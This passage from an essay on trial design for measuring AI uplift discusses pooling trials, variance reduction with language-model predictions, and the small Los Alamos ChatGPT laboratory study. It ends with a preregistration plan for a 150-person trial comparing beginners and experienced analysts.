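For cell culture, the difference in uplift between two equal halves of the participants has a standard error of 15.7 points. Averaging that difference over four such trials would reduce the standard error to 7.9 points. If the true difference varied between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average would be 9.3 points. Some variation is likely, because each trial would test newer models.

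Researchers should therefore not merge data from several trials as if they came from one. Brantner and colleagues simulated sets of ten trials with 500 people each and estimated individual effects with S-learners, X-learners and causal forests. When effects varied between trials, ignoring which trial people came from gave the largest errors. Including the trial as a characteristic worked much better, though for causal forests it stopped working well with 30 trials. Analysing each trial separately did about as well as the better ways of combining them. But the simulated outcomes contained very little random variation, so a single trial looked more informative than a real one would be.

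Even combined trials can leave individual predictions very uncertain. Brantner and colleagues applied the methods to four trials of two antidepressants, with 1,847 patients. The average difference between the drugs was 2.49 points on a depression scale, about five times its standard error. Yet in their preferred analysis, the 95% interval for every patient's estimated difference included zero.

Combining trials also requires shared measures. The four depression trials used the same rating scale and similar entry rules. Existing AI trials have much less in common. The biology trial used a questionnaire about laboratory experience, the Argentine trial used years of education, and the Alibaba trial used earlier customer ratings. New trials would need to give participants the same short tests of skill with AI and skill at the task before random assignment. They would also need similar rules about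 what the control arm may use. Researchers would then need to share data on individual participants, or at least each interaction estimate and its standard error.

Groups have to be compared within each trial. If a trial of novices finds more uplift than a trial of experts, the reason may be that the two trials used different tasks or models.

### Predictions from language models

Language models can sometimes predict how participants will perform, and those predictions can reduce noise in the same way as a baseline test. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) tested this on three existing studies with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When they asked it whether each of 1,003 criminal defendants would reoffend, it answered no every time. They therefore showed it pairs of people and asked which one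 was more likely to have the outcome. Each person's score was the number of times the model chose them.

| Study | What the model saw | Gain, as extra sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of 1,248 scientific papers | Titles and abstracts | Up to nearly 50%, depending on the journal |
| Algebra scores of 19,053 students | Background and an earlier test score | 3% |
| Rearrests of 1,003 defendants | Background and criminal record | None |

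The gain was largest where the model could use text that an ordinary regression could not, and small where an earlier test already predicted the outcome well. Lowe and colleagues use the predictions only to explain variation in outcomes, so bad predictions do not bias the estimated effect. This guarantee fails if the language model's training data included the study's results and its predictions reflect who received the treatment.

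In *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) go further by asking a language model to predict each person's result in each arm. Their method removes the part of the prediction that ordinary characteristics already explain, then weights the remainder by how well it tracks real results among similar people, so useless predictions have little influence. In simulations based on a trial of apps for depression, with 400 to 2,000 people, the estimates varied less than those from standard methods. The simulations also showed that giving the model a few participants' results as examples, then treating its predictions as ordinary characteristics, biased the estimated effect, and more examples made the bias worse.

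Neither paper measures how much these predictions improve the precision of comparisons of uplift between groups. In principle they should help, because reducing unexplained variation makes both these comparisons and estimates of the average effect more precise. Ruan and colleagues prove that their method can reduce the variance of tau(x) as well as that of the average effect. If a prediction improved precision as much as adding 50% more participants, the smallest detectable difference in uplift between two halves of a 150-person trial would fall from 0.91 to 0.75 standard deviations. That would be a useful improvement, but 0.75 is still nearly twice the gap in uplift between the education groups in Argentina.

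In the real depression trial, the method found a significant effect among Hispanic women that standard methods missed. Ruan and colleagues describe this as detecting differences in the treatment's effect, but an effect in one group does not show that other groups responded differently.

### What are small studies for?

The Los Alamos team doubts that statistical tests belong in uplift studies. It randomly gave five of ten employees access to ChatGPT and asked all ten to insert a gene into bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time.

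The team argues that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for a statistical test to be worthwhile, and prefers close observation. In early practice runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that did not exist. A P-value would not have revealed this problem. Familiarity with the equipment may therefore be a moderator, since people who know it would spot the mistake. The team still accepts that larger studies capture more and that a varied group of participants requires many more people.

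*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead calls for stricter statistics. It recommends that researchers require a P-value below 0.005 for new claims, plan subgroup comparisons in advance, and disclose when a trial is too small for them. That threshold is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, and a 150-person trial is too small to detect most differences between groups at that level. But the guidelines also recommend using interviews and chat logs to explain results, and they treat P-values as a graded scale of evidence, so the two positions differ less than the threshold suggests.

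I think the Los Alamos team is right about what a study of ten people can show, but its argument does not extend to a study of 150. Observing participants can suggest which characteristic to test, but finding out whether uplift differs with that characteristic requires a comparison between trial arms. Even an inconclusive comparison is worth publishing with its interval, because later researchers can combine it with others.

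### A plan for 150 people

Suppose researchers want to know whether beginners gain more than experienced analysts from AI help with data analysis. They could register the following plan before the trial:

1. **Participants.** Recruit 75 beginners and 75 people with at least three years' experience. This is the only main moderator.
2. **Before assignment.** Give everyone four short tasks without AI, a practical test of skill with AI, and a questionnaire about their background.
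3. **Assignment.** Randomise separately within each group, and keep people in the same arm throughout to avoid carry-over.
4. **Outcome.** Average each person's scores on four new tasks. Graders who do not know the arm award points for fixed steps, and the researchers report the share of finished tasks separately.
5. **Main analysis.** Fit Y = b0 + b1 × W + b2 × G + b3 × W × G + b4 × baseline score, with G equal to +½ for experienced people and −½ for beginners. Then b1 is the average uplift and b3 is the difference between the groups. Include everyone who was assigned to an arm, and state in advance how to handle missing scores.
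6. **Precision.** With the same assumptions as in the first table of this section, b3 has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The trial can reliably detect a difference of 11 points, compared with 19 for a single task and no baseline test. If the true difference is 5 points, it has only about a 25% chance of finding it.
7. **Strength of evidence.** Report b3 with its 95% interval whatever the result. Call a P-value between 0.005 and 0.05 suggestive.
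8. **Secondary analyses.** Test skill with AI on its full scale as a second moderator. Estimate uplift by field of study with partial pooling, and show the results for two values of v. Label any causal forest as exploratory, and don't name the people who gain most unless its ranking passes a test on held-out participants.
9. **Observation.** Save all the chat logs, and watch 20 randomly chosen people at work to see where the AI helps or misleads them.
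10. **If the result is unclear.** An interval from −8 to 7 points would make differences much larger than 8 points unlikely. The researchers should not report it as evidence that both groups gain equally, and should share the anonymised data so that others can add them to later trials.
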